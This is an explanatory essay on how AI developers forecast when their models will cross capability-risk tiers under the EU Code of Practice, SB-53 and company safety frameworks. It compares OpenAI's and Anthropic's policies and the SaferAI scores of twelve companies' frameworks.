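The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to define tiers of risk and to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

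A developer could derive this estimate from forecasts for its planned runs. Suppose it gives a model due in March a 17% chance of exceeding the current tier, and a larger model due in September a 60% chance. The chance that at least one exceeds the tier by September is then 60% or more. It would be 67% if the two outcomes were independent, but the true figure is probably lower because the same forecasting error could affect both models.

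The Code also asks companies to use strong elicitation when they test models. They should try to match the effort of realistic attackers and reduce the risk of underestimating a model, for example by adjusting its scaffold, tools and inference compute or by fine-tuning it. Such tests measure present capability better, but companies still have to estimate what people will achieve with methods that don't yet exist.

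OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of its safety framework under the Code. OpenAI treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, and adds safety margins when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It defines three tiers each for hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and describes what a model at each tier could do, but gives no expected dates. Companies that sign the Code give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may see estimates that the public doesn't.

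The law and a company's own policy can also define harm differently. For regulatory purposes, OpenAI counts a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident as severe. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A forecast that a planned model will stay below the threshold for severe harm could therefore be right under one definition and wrong under the other.

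The California law SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including for models they use internally. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Because the fine depends on what the company has promised, a cautious lawyer might advise against promising precise forecasts.

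OpenAI asked the US Congress in September 2026 for mandatory national AI safety rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists the requested measures as common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. A pre-deployment evaluation would come after the developer had trained the model and perhaps used it internally for weeks.

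### How the policies score

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
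|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

Capability thresholds belong to the last area, which scores lowest even when the best practices of all twelve companies are combined. Copying competitors would therefore help less there than in governance, where other industries offer established models. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit, a developer can't decide whether a 17% chance that a model lands above the useful-but-manageable band is too high.

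The researchers argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. They also point out that better scaffolds can make new safeguards necessary even if a model hasn't changed. But the study measured written commitments, and a company could make good forecasts internally without promising to. The study also came out before Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's proposal for safety cases.

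### Why developers avoid precise forecasts

Anthropic said it dropped the sixfold buffer mainly because nobody knew how to calculate the right one. It said the science of evaluation was not mature enough for confident predictions. In 2024, it also disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

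Zvi had made the opposite argument about OpenAI's first framework. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that no company can find everything that internet users eventually will, so it has to extrapolate beyond its own results and set its thresholds lower.

Uncertainty about elicitation is a reason for a larger buffer. But at the highest rate in the table of buffers, a developer that tests every six months would need a buffer of about 25, and would have to apply its strictest safeguards to many models that were nowhere near dangerous. A reasonable compromise would be to choose a buffer that covers most plausible rates, publish the assumed rate and revise it as evidence comes in.

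Another defence was that models were still far from being dangerous. Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as choosing the best of several answers, but judged the risk of substantially underestimating its models to be low. A member of its staff corrected this in a reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, saying that the tests had significantly underestimated the models, but that the models were so far below the danger levels that better elicitation was unlikely to close the gap.

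That defence has weakened. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that its models could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, although it concluded that Opus 4.6 could not. In the same month, it dropped the forecasting requirement from its policy. A modest gain from elicitation matters more when a model is closer to a dangerous level of capability, so the forecasts would have been more useful than before.

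Anthropic's main reason for the wider rewrite is that if one company pauses while competitors with weaker safeguards continue, the world may end up less safe. A lead author of the new version adds, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is, on balance, better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It leaves open whether the change will do more good than harm, which depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. These arguments against promising to stop at a fixed level of capability have much less force against forecasting, since a company can estimate what its next model will be able to do without promising to pause.

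Secrecy may be a more serious obstacle, because a useful forecast could reveal how much compute a company plans to use and when. Anthropic already allows itself to remove trade secrets and details of its training methods from published Risk Reports. It also plans to show outside reviewers nearly complete versions, and must do so if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

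A developer could handle forecasts in the same way, by giving them to a reviewer before training and publishing them with the results after release. OpenAI did something similar when it published its forecasts of GPT-4's loss and programming scores alongside the actual figures. Those forecasts did not cover what the model would later be able to do with better elicitation. To check a forecast of that, the developer would have to state an elicitation budget and a date in advance, then test the model again on that date.
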